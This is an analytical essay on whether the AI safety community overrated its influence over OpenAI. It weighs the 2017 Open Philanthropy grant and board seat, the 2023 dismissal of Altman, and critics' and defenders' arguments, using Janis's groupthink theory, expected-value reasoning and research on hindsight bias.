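# Did the AI safety community overrate its influence over OpenAI? From the 2017 grant to the 2023 board crisis

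## The events and the charge of groupthink

The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, faces the charge that it believed it had more influence over OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, than the evidence warranted. The dispute is about whether this is true and, if so, whether the error was groupthink, in particular the symptom that the psychologist Irving Janis called the illusion of invulnerability.

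### The people and organisations

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI, it summarised the laboratory's mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Sam Altman, a co-founder, was chief executive. By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but the board could still legally dismiss Altman, and its duty was to the mission, whatever the investors thought.

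Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The journalist Karen Hao describes its origin in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Holden Karnofsky left a hedge fund and in 2007 founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's 2011 partnership with the couple's foundation became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was its executive director when it made the OpenAI grant.

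Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, was behind much of this giving. Its central tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion lives is worth as much as saving a million for certain. Effective altruists therefore take improbable but enormous harms seriously, and Hao lists rogue AI, along with pandemics and nuclear war, among the dangers that the movement's leaders singled out. The AI safety community overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct from it, and some of its members reject the label.

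Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) describes the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of effective altruism's main institutions. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

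### Timeline

- **2015.** Altman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **March 2017.** Open Philanthropy recommends a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years, and Karnofsky joins the board.
- **2019.** OpenAI creates its for-profit subsidiary.
- **2021.** Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff announce a rival company, Anthropic. Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board and Toner joins it.
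- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **17 November 2023.** The board dismisses Altman.
- **22 November 2023.** After nearly all of OpenAI's employees have threatened to quit, the company announces that Altman will return under a new board.
- **2025.** OpenAI restructures. The charity becomes the OpenAI Foundation, and the business becomes OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.
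- **2026.** A court hears sworn testimony from former OpenAI directors.
- **9 September 2026.** Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), announces in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he is joining the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also becomes a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

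### What Janis meant by groupthink

William H. Whyte Jr. coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, according to a Montgomery College textbook chapter, *Groupthink*. Janis, a psychologist at Yale, later gave it its present meaning while trying to explain the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles in April 1961. President Kennedy's advisers were able men, and Janis did not think stupidity or any one adviser's quirks could explain why they approved such a poor plan, so he looked for the cause in how they behaved as a group.

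In *Groupthink*, a 1971 article for *Psychology Today*, Janis defined the term as the way people think when "concurrence-seeking", the drive to agree with one another, becomes so strong in a close-knit group that its members tend to stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His 1972 book shifted the emphasis to motive. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes its definition, in which the members' "strivings for unanimity" overcome their motivation to appraise other courses of action realistically. The second edition (1982) kept that definition and described the conditions for groupthink more fully. A fairly cohesive group is necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks methodical procedures, or draws its members from one background and ideology. Stress makes it more likely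 still.

In Janis's theory, members absorb the group's norms and stop criticising without noticing, rather than staying silent for fear of punishment. He also allowed that any close group may occasionally show a symptom without harm to its decisions, so even good evidence of a single symptom would not establish that a group suffered from groupthink.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink: an illusion of invulnerability, rationalisations that explain warnings away, an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on anyone who voices doubt, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. He later classed the illusion of invulnerability and the belief in the group's morality as forms of overestimating the group, which is why people who think the AI safety community overrated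 itself cite the illusion of invulnerability rather than, say, self-censorship.

Janis derived the symptoms of groupthink from historical cases rather than experiments. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes how Janis compared four American decisions that ended badly (the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) with two that ended well (the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis). He added the Watergate cover-up in 1982. Because he knew how every case had turned out before he began, his method is open to a bias toward finding bad thinking behind bad results, and anyone who applies his list to OpenAI after November 2023 runs the same risk. Later researchers disagree about how well the theory holds up, and *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) objects that textbooks present it as established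 fact.

### The four parts of the illusion of invulnerability

Janis's two-sentence description of the symptom in 1971 makes several claims. Most or all members of the group share an illusion that reassures them about obvious dangers. The illusion makes them over-optimistic and willing to take "extraordinary risks", and causes them to miss "clear warnings of danger". Each claim can be true or false separately, and the Bay of Pigs shows what it takes for them to be true.

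1. *The belief is shared.* One optimist in a cautious group is not enough, though Janis's "most or all" leaves room for a dissenter. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, wrote a memorandum against the invasion and then kept silent in the meetings. Evidence on this point has to come from several members, and preferably from what they said in private.

2. *The belief is too optimistic.* Kennedy's advisers assumed that the United States could keep its part in the invasion secret, and they were wrong. The fair standard is what a group could have known when it decided, because a reasonable estimate can also turn out badly.

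3. *The belief leads to extreme risk.* The advisers accepted the CIA's plan uncritically and gave no thought to the worldwide revulsion that would follow if people learned who was behind it. Janis makes a causal claim here. A group that sees a danger, weighs it and goes ahead anyway has taken a risk, but not because of an illusion. His article does not say how large a risk must be to count as extraordinary, so readers have to supply the threshold themselves.

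4. *The group disregards clear warnings.* News of the plan began to leak before the landing, and the advisers went on believing in secrecy. For a warning to count, it must have reached the group in time and been plain enough to act on. Objections that critics first published after the event do not qualify.

All four parts concern danger. A foundation that wrongly expects a board seat to change a company has misjudged its own power, but it may still have been fully aware that the company was dangerous. Janis's term covers this error only if the foundation also felt safe from the consequences of being wrong.

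### Words for error and words for power

Several milder terms than groupthink could describe what went wrong, if anything did, and they need different evidence.

*Overconfidence* means believing that an outcome is more likely, or one's judgement more accurate, than the evidence available at the time warranted. Open Philanthropy would have been overconfident in 2017 if it had thought its grant would probably make OpenAI safer when the evidence supported only a slim chance.

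*Illusion of control* is overestimating how much one's own actions determine an outcome. A director would be under this illusion if they credited the board seat with a safety project that OpenAI's researchers would have started anyway. Someone can think an AI catastrophe quite likely and still exaggerate how much one board seat could do about it.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, once it is known. Anyone who knows that Altman was back within days may feel that the directors should have foreseen it, but Semafor reported that OpenAI's biggest corporate backers had seemed untroubled by its unusual governance until that week.

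The argument about OpenAI also mixes two kinds of power. *Formal power* is what a person or board is legally entitled to do, and the directors used theirs to dismiss Altman. *Effective power* is what a person or board can do and make last, given how staff, investors and managers respond. The directors did not have enough effective power to make the dismissal last once nearly all employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

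*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the board seat. If OpenAI would have hired the same safety researchers with other donors' money, the grant had no counterfactual influence on their hiring. Open Philanthropy included a version of this test in its questions for later review, asking whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so any answer is an inference.

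### Which community?

"The AI safety community" can mean at least three groups of people here, and evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others.

The smallest group is the handful of people who decided on the grant: Karnofsky, his colleagues at Open Philanthropy and the technical advisers they consulted. The foundation disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Janis wrote about small groups with close ties like these. But the foundation also held discussions with other organisations before it decided, including some that worked on safety, which is some evidence that the group was not closed to outside views. The public record has no account of the deliberations comparable to the memoirs and official histories that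 Janis had for the Kennedy White House.

The charge of groupthink in its loosest form is aimed at the wider AI safety community of researchers, forum writers, donors and laboratory staff. Hao cites estimates that the community's funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The movement's online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, to steer them from inside. Hao writes that effective altruism professed independent thinking while it drifted toward dogma, and that in Silicon Valley its members largely worked, lived and dated among themselves. Semafor's reporter likewise found the groups linked to the movement isolated from everyone else who studies the harms of technology. If these descriptions are right, they show insulation and sameness of outlook,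 which Janis counted among the conditions that make groupthink likelier, but they don't show groupthink itself. The network never made a joint decision about OpenAI, so it is hard to say what choice groupthink would have spoiled.

The directors of 2023 did make a joint decision, in a small group and under pressure, but how far they belonged to the community is disputed. Semafor counted Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as people with deep ties to effective altruism and described Sutskever as broadly sympathetic to its views on AI, whereas OpenAI had told a journalist two months earlier that none of its directors were effective altruists. The case for Toner and McCauley rests on their jobs and board seats in the movement's institutions. The case for D'Angelo is thinner, since Semafor relied on his past work with Moskovitz at Facebook, his seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana,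 and the similarity of some of his remarks about AI. Karnofsky, whose seat the grant had secured, left the board in 2021 and took no part in the vote.

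## The case that the community overrated its influence

Critics of the 2017 grant mainly argue that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy little say over OpenAI. They also argue that OpenAI had more influence on the AI safety community than the reverse, because it got more out of the community than the community got out of it. The critics wrote mostly on internet forums, and some of their premises have much better support than others.

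### The seat bought little

Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, put this argument in its harshest form in 2024. He began with three premises:

1. OpenAI was putting progress in AI ahead of safety.
2. Anyone should have expected this, because companies and people rarely turn down huge profits and power, whatever they promised beforehand.
3. Decision makers who never suffer for terrible decisions have nothing at stake in making good ones.

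He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should take part in decisions about AI safety again. He added that he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

None of these premises concerns what the seat did. A commenter called Buck objected that "OAI is bad" would not show that the grant was bad, since Open Philanthropy had given the money to gain a role in OpenAI's decisions and not to speed it up. If OpenAI was always going to neglect safety, a seat that made it neglect safety a little less might still have been worth having. Fowler accepted that this was the grant's purpose and offered an argument that does concern the seat. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

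1. Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence over OpenAI's safety and governance.
2. If it had gained much influence, the board could have removed Altman in 2023.
3. The board could not make his removal last.
4. So the grant had an "underwhelming governance impact", and Open Philanthropy should have foreseen this.

Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant supports the opening premise, and the failed dismissal is a matter of record. But Fowler merely asserts that a lasting dismissal is the right test of influence. A director can get a safety question onto the agenda, or a researcher hired, without winning a fight over the chief executive. To show that the seat achieved little, a critic would need board minutes, or testimony about what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky. Board meetings are private, as another commenter pointed out, and Fowler had no such evidence. Karnofsky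 had also been off the board for two years when it dismissed Altman, so the dismissal is evidence about the effective power of the 2023 board and only indirectly about what Open Philanthropy bought in 2017.

Fowler's case that the failure was foreseeable is also thin. It rests on a general point about profit and power, and OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it took the money. One participant replied that nonprofits can also amass wealth and power but can't pay the wealth out to shareholders. That is true, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's board would be able to do. Evidence from 2017 that the directors would be weak, such as a plan to depend on outside investors, would support his case much better. Fowler confirmed that he thought the grant was obviously bad in advance, but said he had no time to write out the full case.

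Other critics concentrate on the price. One forum commenter called the grant "pretty expensive for a board seat" and saw a lot of potential downside in unrestricted money. Open Philanthropy did give the money as general support, so OpenAI could spend it on research that brought dangerous AI closer. It is harder to say whether the seat was expensive, because nobody in these threads gave the price of a comparable one. Fowler roughly estimated that the $30 million could instead have run an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety, for about a decade at its 2017 budget, paid for a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety for three to five years running, or saved about 1,300 children's lives. These comparisons don't show that any of the alternatives would have reduced the risk from AI by more.

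Some replies to Fowler criticised how the AI safety side had used its position. Wei Dai recalled that in 2022 someone had asked Karnofsky about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, under which departing staff promise not to criticise the company. Karnofsky answered that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and hadn't signed one. Wei Dai thought he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI or the director who shared his concerns, and concluded that if the grant was a ticket to "the inside game", an attempt to change a company from within, its holders had played it terribly. Another commenter thought the grant might still have been reasonable and that the real mistake was losing the board seat, which nobody seemed to have fought hard to keep. On either view, the AI safety side had a chance of real influence and wasted it, which is a different complaint from saying that the seat could never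 have been worth much.

Ebenezer Dukakis objected to Fowler's demand for punishment. He argued that a detailed review of what went wrong would need the cooperation of the people who made the decision, and that they are unlikely to cooperate if everyone has already found them guilty. He pointed to the "blameless postmortem" that Google's engineers write after a failure, in which they look for causes without accusing anyone, because people who fear blame hide problems. The reply was that this works inside a company, where managers can hold staff to account, but it is unclear whom Karnofsky and Christiano answer to. Dukakis agreed that this made a difference and said he would have more sympathy with a call for an investigation or an apology. His objection has some force, because the evidence that could settle what the board seat achieved is largely in the memories and files of the people Fowler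 wanted to exclude.

### The influence ran the other way

The claim that OpenAI gained the upper hand is much older than the board crisis. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, published it within weeks of the grant. Some people had called the seat cheap, since OpenAI's backers had pledged about a billion dollars and $30 million was only 3% of that. Hoffman thought the seat was expensive "precisely because it is so low", meaning the price. His reasoning has four steps:

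1. Open Philanthropy's money was too small a share of OpenAI's funds to matter much to it.
2. OpenAI would not have given away a board seat for something that didn't matter to it.
3. So it must have wanted something else.
4. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public backing for OpenAI as a venture in AI safety.

He expected the harm to appear later. He told a sceptical reader that in a year's time, someone deciding how to help with AI safety would see the grant and take it as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded other AI safety organisations, and if those kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, that person would take their silence for agreement.

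The first step is the easiest to check, and it looks doubtful. Readers told Hoffman at the time that money pledged is not the same as money received. Fowler, arguing that the grant had sped OpenAI up, later quoted Wikipedia's figure that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. That implies total spending of about $32 million, so $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy would have covered nearly a third of it. The two critics' arguments therefore conflict, because if the money mattered enough to speed up OpenAI's research, OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to accept it.

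Hoffman anticipated this objection and argued that the grant was a mistake whether or not the money mattered, because money that did matter would have enlarged an organisation that was making AI riskier. That argument only works for people who already think OpenAI was doing harm. His companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, gave one reason to think so. OpenAI presented short-run work on making AI more capable as a route to safe superintelligence, and he argued that this would draw attention and resources away from groups working directly on the long-run problem. He suspected that those groups would find it harder to raise money. Hao cites estimates that spending on AI safety research rose sharply in the following years, which is evidence against this, but the totals don't show how much went to the kind of organisation Hoffman had in mind.

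Nobody in 2017 could show what OpenAI wanted. A reader writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely connected to both organisations, asked Hoffman for any sign that OpenAI needed legitimacy, since it already had funding, famous founders and success in hiring. She suggested that OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and had charged for it only so that it could more easily refuse everyone else. Hoffman replied that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy gave, and that most rival explanations implied Open Philanthropy was misleading the public. That is a sensible rule for judging Open Philanthropy, but Hoffman's own theory depends on OpenAI's motive, and he quoted nobody at OpenAI who said they wanted an endorsement.

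Hoffman also suggested that the size of the grant, sixty times what MIRI had received, was meant to put other AI safety groups in their place. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* gave more mundane explanations: machine-learning researchers cost more to hire than mathematicians, and Open Philanthropy had already said it saw little potential in MIRI's research agenda.

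Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, made a fuller version of the argument after the board crisis. Someone had credited Altman with putting effective altruists on the board at some risk to himself. Tyre thought it was better explained as a trade in which OpenAI gave up a seat and got money, endorsement, recruits and the silence of people who might otherwise have denounced it. Once ChatGPT had made the company rich and famous, he thought, Altman no longer needed the people he had traded with and moved to get rid of them. Tyre said he was far from the events and not confident about his account.

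| Part of the exchange | Evidence that would establish it | What the critics offer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenAI's accounts from 2017 to 2019 | The grant itself, and one figure for spending in 2017 |
| Endorsement | People who say they trusted OpenAI more because of the grant | Hoffman's forecast, which is plausible but untested |
| Recruits | Staff explaining why they joined | Fowler's impressions from conferences and job boards |
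| Silence | Critics who held back, and their reasons | Tyre's impression of the community's mood |
| A deliberate trade | Messages or testimony from OpenAI's founders | Tyre's offer to bet on it at even odds |

Recruitment is the best-supported way the community influenced OpenAI, though little of it leads back to the grant. Commenters on *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* complained that readers took a listing by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, as an endorsement of the employer. That would explain how the movement's institutions sent people to OpenAI, but 80,000 Hours could have listed the jobs whether or not Karnofsky had a seat on OpenAI's board. Ryan Greenblatt conceded more in July 2023, in reply to Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*. He defended the grant but called its implicit endorsement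 of OpenAI the main downside he could imagine. He guessed that people with the movement's motives had shortened AI timelines by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, a far larger effect than the money had. He also thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant. If he is right on both counts, the community did a great deal for OpenAI's progress, but only a small part of that depended on the grant.

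The grant's role in the community's public silence about OpenAI is harder to establish. Tyre thought that many effective altruists had privately come to believe OpenAI was bad but said little in public, and that the grant was a major cause, though he doubted it was enough on its own. In a 2022 exchange, another critic argued that lobbying against OpenAI would not have been hard, and that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had discouraged it by cooperating openly with the company. But the grant plainly didn't silence Hoffman, and non-disparagement agreements could also explain why former employees kept quiet. Someone would have to ask the people who stayed silent to distinguish the effect of the grant from that of the agreements.

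One reply to the idea of a deliberate trade noted that Altman was co-chair of the board in 2017 and did not become chief executive until two years later. Another told an even more cynical story, in which Altman expected Elon Musk, his fellow co-chair, to run OpenAI and wanted principled directors who might one day remove Musk. A more charitable commenter thought Altman had given away power sincerely and regretted it once the company turned out to be worth a fortune. These stories fit the public facts about as well as Tyre's does.

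Even if Tyre is right about the exchange, that wouldn't prove that the AI safety side overrated its influence, because people can knowingly trade an endorsement for a seat and think the trade fair. The critics would also have to show that Open Philanthropy expected more from the seat, or less harm from the endorsement, than the evidence in 2017 warranted.

### Who said so before November 2023

One commenter in the Fowler thread suggested checking whether people had predicted the bad outcome at the time, which is a good test of claims that it was predictable. Fowler had wanted "objective third parties" to review the grantmakers' past decisions, but when questioned he agreed that people who had foreseen the problem would be better judges.

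Hoffman made the argument about endorsement in 2017, before the outcome was known. The critic of 2022 and NickLaing also wrote before Altman's dismissal. In July 2023, NickLaing replied to Remmelt that even a tiny contribution to speeding up the AI race could make the grant harmful overall. These critics could still be wrong, but hindsight bias can't explain their views.

There is less evidence that critics argued early on that the board seat would bring little influence. Fowler, Wei Dai and Tyre all wrote after Altman's return, and Fowler's main evidence is that return. Hoffman had warned earlier about what OpenAI would gain, but his post doesn't predict that the board would be unable to control its chief executive. One participant in the Fowler thread claimed to have argued publicly since 2018 that trying to change AI laboratories from inside would fail because of bad incentives and conflicts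 of interest. Those comments would be the best evidence that the weakness was visible early, but the participant only offered to find them and did not link to them.

### Founding OpenAI and funding it

Critics of the grant sometimes cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, but his best-known complaint is about the creation of OpenAI in 2015, more than a year before Open Philanthropy made the grant. He thinks OpenAI's creation destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI and replaced it with a contest over who would get there first. His argument depends on comparing the actual world with one in which OpenAI never existed. Critics of the grant have to compare the actual world with one in which OpenAI existed without the $30 million and without Karnofsky on the board, and that difference is much smaller and harder to see.

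The commenter who drew this distinction in the 2022 exchange agreed with Yudkowsky that founding OpenAI was a terrible idea but was unsure about the grant. If the harm was already done by 2017, putting someone who understood the risks on the board might have been sensible.

Some critics also blame the AI safety community for OpenAI's founding, because they think its warnings helped inspire the company. Remmelt lists a 2015 conference as one of the community's possible contributions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held the conference, and Musk attended it before he co-founded OpenAI. If the conference or the ideas behind it did help bring about OpenAI's founding, the community had a large influence on the company without intending it, and its mistake was to underrate the effect of its warnings.

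## The case that the grant was a limited bet

Defenders of the grant say it bought Open Philanthropy a chance to influence a company that might turn out to matter enormously, not control over it. If so, the board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 means at most that the bet lost, which can happen even to people who judged the odds correctly. Ryan Greenblatt worried about the grant's implicit endorsement of OpenAI, but in 2023 he still called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, measured by its counterfactual good. He thought the board seat had made it notably easier to influence OpenAI, that this influence had increased the company's emphasis on alignment, and that $30 million was cheap for this.

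### Karnofsky's own account

Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (2023), a podcast interview, asked Karnofsky about the risk that some of his giving did harm, and raised the OpenAI grant as an example. Karnofsky made four points in reply:

1. Part of the purpose was a board seat for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance at a "crucial early time" in its development.
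2. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that is bad if nothing else changes, but it isn't the only consideration.
3. OpenAI has set some important precedents, and it is probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place.
4. The grant is a separate question from whether OpenAI is good for the world, because much of the point was to take part in early decisions rather than to boost the company.

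The fourth point matters most because the grant did not create OpenAI. If Karnofsky is right that the grant was meant to buy the seat, he can accept much criticism of OpenAI and still defend the grant. But he has to show that the seat made a difference. In this answer he said only that taking part was beneficial and important, without naming a decision that his presence had changed.

His overall verdict is unclear. According to the transcript, he said he does not look back on the grant as one of the better ones Open Philanthropy made, "not one of the worse ones". The two halves don't fit together, and the rest of his answer suggests he meant it was one of the better ones.

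Patel released the interview in January 2023, ten months before the board dismissed Altman, so Karnofsky was not responding to that failure. He had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and added that he hadn't meant to say his views were unaffected by the conflict of interest. These interests may bias him in opposite directions. They don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to rely on the argument and the 2017 documents rather than on his opinion of how the grant turned out.

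### A funder that expects most bets to fail

Karnofsky told Patel that his job is to find ten things and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", on the off chance that the tenth succeeds well enough to make up for the rest. He had explained this approach eleven months before the grant in an Open Philanthropy essay, *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), where he wrote that the foundation was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail.

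Karnofsky's example compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and he considered them equally promising.

Karnofsky argued that risky grants would often do more good than safer ones. Foundations don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to voters, so they can support ideas that companies and governments won't fund. Some philanthropists have had enormous successes this way. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, because people remember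 the successes and forget the failures. But he thought there were few enough prominent philanthropists that this bias didn't fully explain the successes.

OpenAI only partly fits the pattern of hits-based giving. Karnofsky's ideal grant supported something whose potential most of the world didn't see, and he advised hesitating over projects that suited other funders. OpenAI already had famous backers and about a billion dollars in pledges. The hits-based argument is therefore a weak reason to fund OpenAI's research, but a better reason to buy a board seat, if no other funder was going to use one to press for safety.

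There is a second difference. In Karnofsky's example a failed grant does nothing, so the most the funder can lose is its money. Suppose instead, with an invented figure, that each failure caused 600 deaths. The expected value of the risky grant would then be:

0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 600 = 500 − 540 = −40

The risky grant is now worse than giving nothing, even though its chance of success and its best outcome haven't changed. Critics who say the grant sped up dangerous AI are making this kind of objection, and a defender can't answer them by saying that most bets fail. Karnofsky allowed for the problem in his essay by asking grantmakers to consider how much damage a badly misguided project could do. But when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it said general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial on its own, and did not discuss the possibility that the money would speed up dangerous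 AI.

### How much one failure can show

Suppose that the bet did fail. A simple calculation shows how much anyone can learn from that. All the numbers in it are invented.

Let the "true chance" be the chance of decisive influence over OpenAI that a careful observer would have estimated from the evidence available in 2017. Suppose it was either 10% or 60%, and someone looking back considers the two equally likely. The influence then does not appear.

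- If the true chance was 10%, failure had a probability of 90%.
- If the true chance was 60%, failure had a probability of 40%.
- Taking both cases together, failure had a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.
- The low figure accounts for 0.45 of that 0.65, which is about 69%.

The failure raises the probability of the low figure from 50% to about 69%. This supports the critics' view that the seat was never likely to bring much influence, but not strongly. Someone who initially thought the low figure was only 20% likely would raise that to 36% and would still think the seat had probably been a good prospect.

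The calculation also leaves out how likely Open Philanthropy thought success was. Overconfidence is the estimated chance of success minus the true chance, so the same failure could have occurred under any of the combinations below.

| Open Philanthropy's belief | If the true chance was 10% | If the true chance was 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Accurate | Too pessimistic by 50 points |
| 60% | Too optimistic by 50 points | Accurate |

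After the failure, the average estimate of the true chance of success is about 25% (69% of the weight on 10%, 31% on 60%). A foundation that had believed in a 10% chance would look about 15 points too pessimistic, and one that had believed in 60% would look about 35 points too optimistic. Nobody can tell from what happened to Altman which estimate Open Philanthropy held, so critics who accuse it of overconfidence need separate evidence of its beliefs.

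When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was generally willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Defenders can fairly cite this because it was written before anyone knew the outcome. But it describes a general policy and gives no probability for the OpenAI grant. Elsewhere in the announcement, Open Philanthropy was more confident, calling close involvement with a leading AI laboratory "likely one of the most effective avenues available to us" for increasing work on AI risk. The two statements are consistent if the small chance was of something like preventing a catastrophe and the likely benefits were more modest, such as more safety research. In that case, the small chance of a large impact doesn't excuse a failure to produce the modest benefits.

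The announcement is also imperfect evidence of what the decision makers privately thought. The grant's investigator reviewed it but didn't write it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Karnofsky had separated grant decisions from public write-ups because he feared that staff would otherwise avoid grants that were hard to explain. The internal write-up for the decision makers would be much better evidence.

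A long record of similar bets would help too. Ten independent bets that each have a 10% chance of success would all fail about 35% of the time, but if each had a 60% chance, they would all fail only about 0.01% of the time. A funder's whole portfolio can therefore show whether its estimates are realistic, but the outcome of one board seat can't.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone judging the grant after November 2023 also has to allow for hindsight bias. In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

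One group of students read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the description. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons between students who had been told an outcome and students who hadn't. In all 24, the students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

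In a second experiment he told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who hadn't been told. Either they didn't notice how knowing the ending affected their answers or they couldn't undo the effect.

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have found effects of different sizes. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear bias, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and the pooled difference across all comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. People may be able to correct the bias in some conditions. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive,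 and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged with hindsight gave the actual outcome a probability of about 59%. They lowered this to about 49% when the experimenters then asked them to judge in foresight.

Hindsight bias of this size can make a critic too sure, but it can't create a strong conviction by itself, so it matters to this dispute without settling it. Suppose knowing the outcome doubles the odds people give it, as it roughly did for Fischhoff's students. Someone who in 2017 would have put the chance that the seat would fail at 60% will now think it was 75%, and someone who now thinks it was 95% would have said about 90% in 2017. However, the students had no stake in a war in Nepal, and many of the people arguing about OpenAI have friends, careers or money involved, so the size of the bias could easily be different for them.

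Defenders are subject to the same bias. Fischhoff also described a study in which people estimated the probability of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to remember their estimates afterwards. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Open Philanthropy staff who now try to recall how likely they thought failure was in 2017 would probably also give too high a figure, even if they were being honest. Their writing from the time is therefore better evidence of what they expected than their recollections are.

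*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's work, treats underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. Critics who say the outcome was obvious all along may therefore be making the same kind of error they accuse Open Philanthropy of.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

A serious weakness of the limited-bet defence is that if a funder says only that it is taking a small chance of a large gain, no result can show that it was wrong, because success would be taken as proof of a good bet and failure was likely anyway. That description fits foolish grants as well as shrewd ones. To make the bet testable, the funder has to say beforehand what it expects to change, by when, and how likely it thinks that is.

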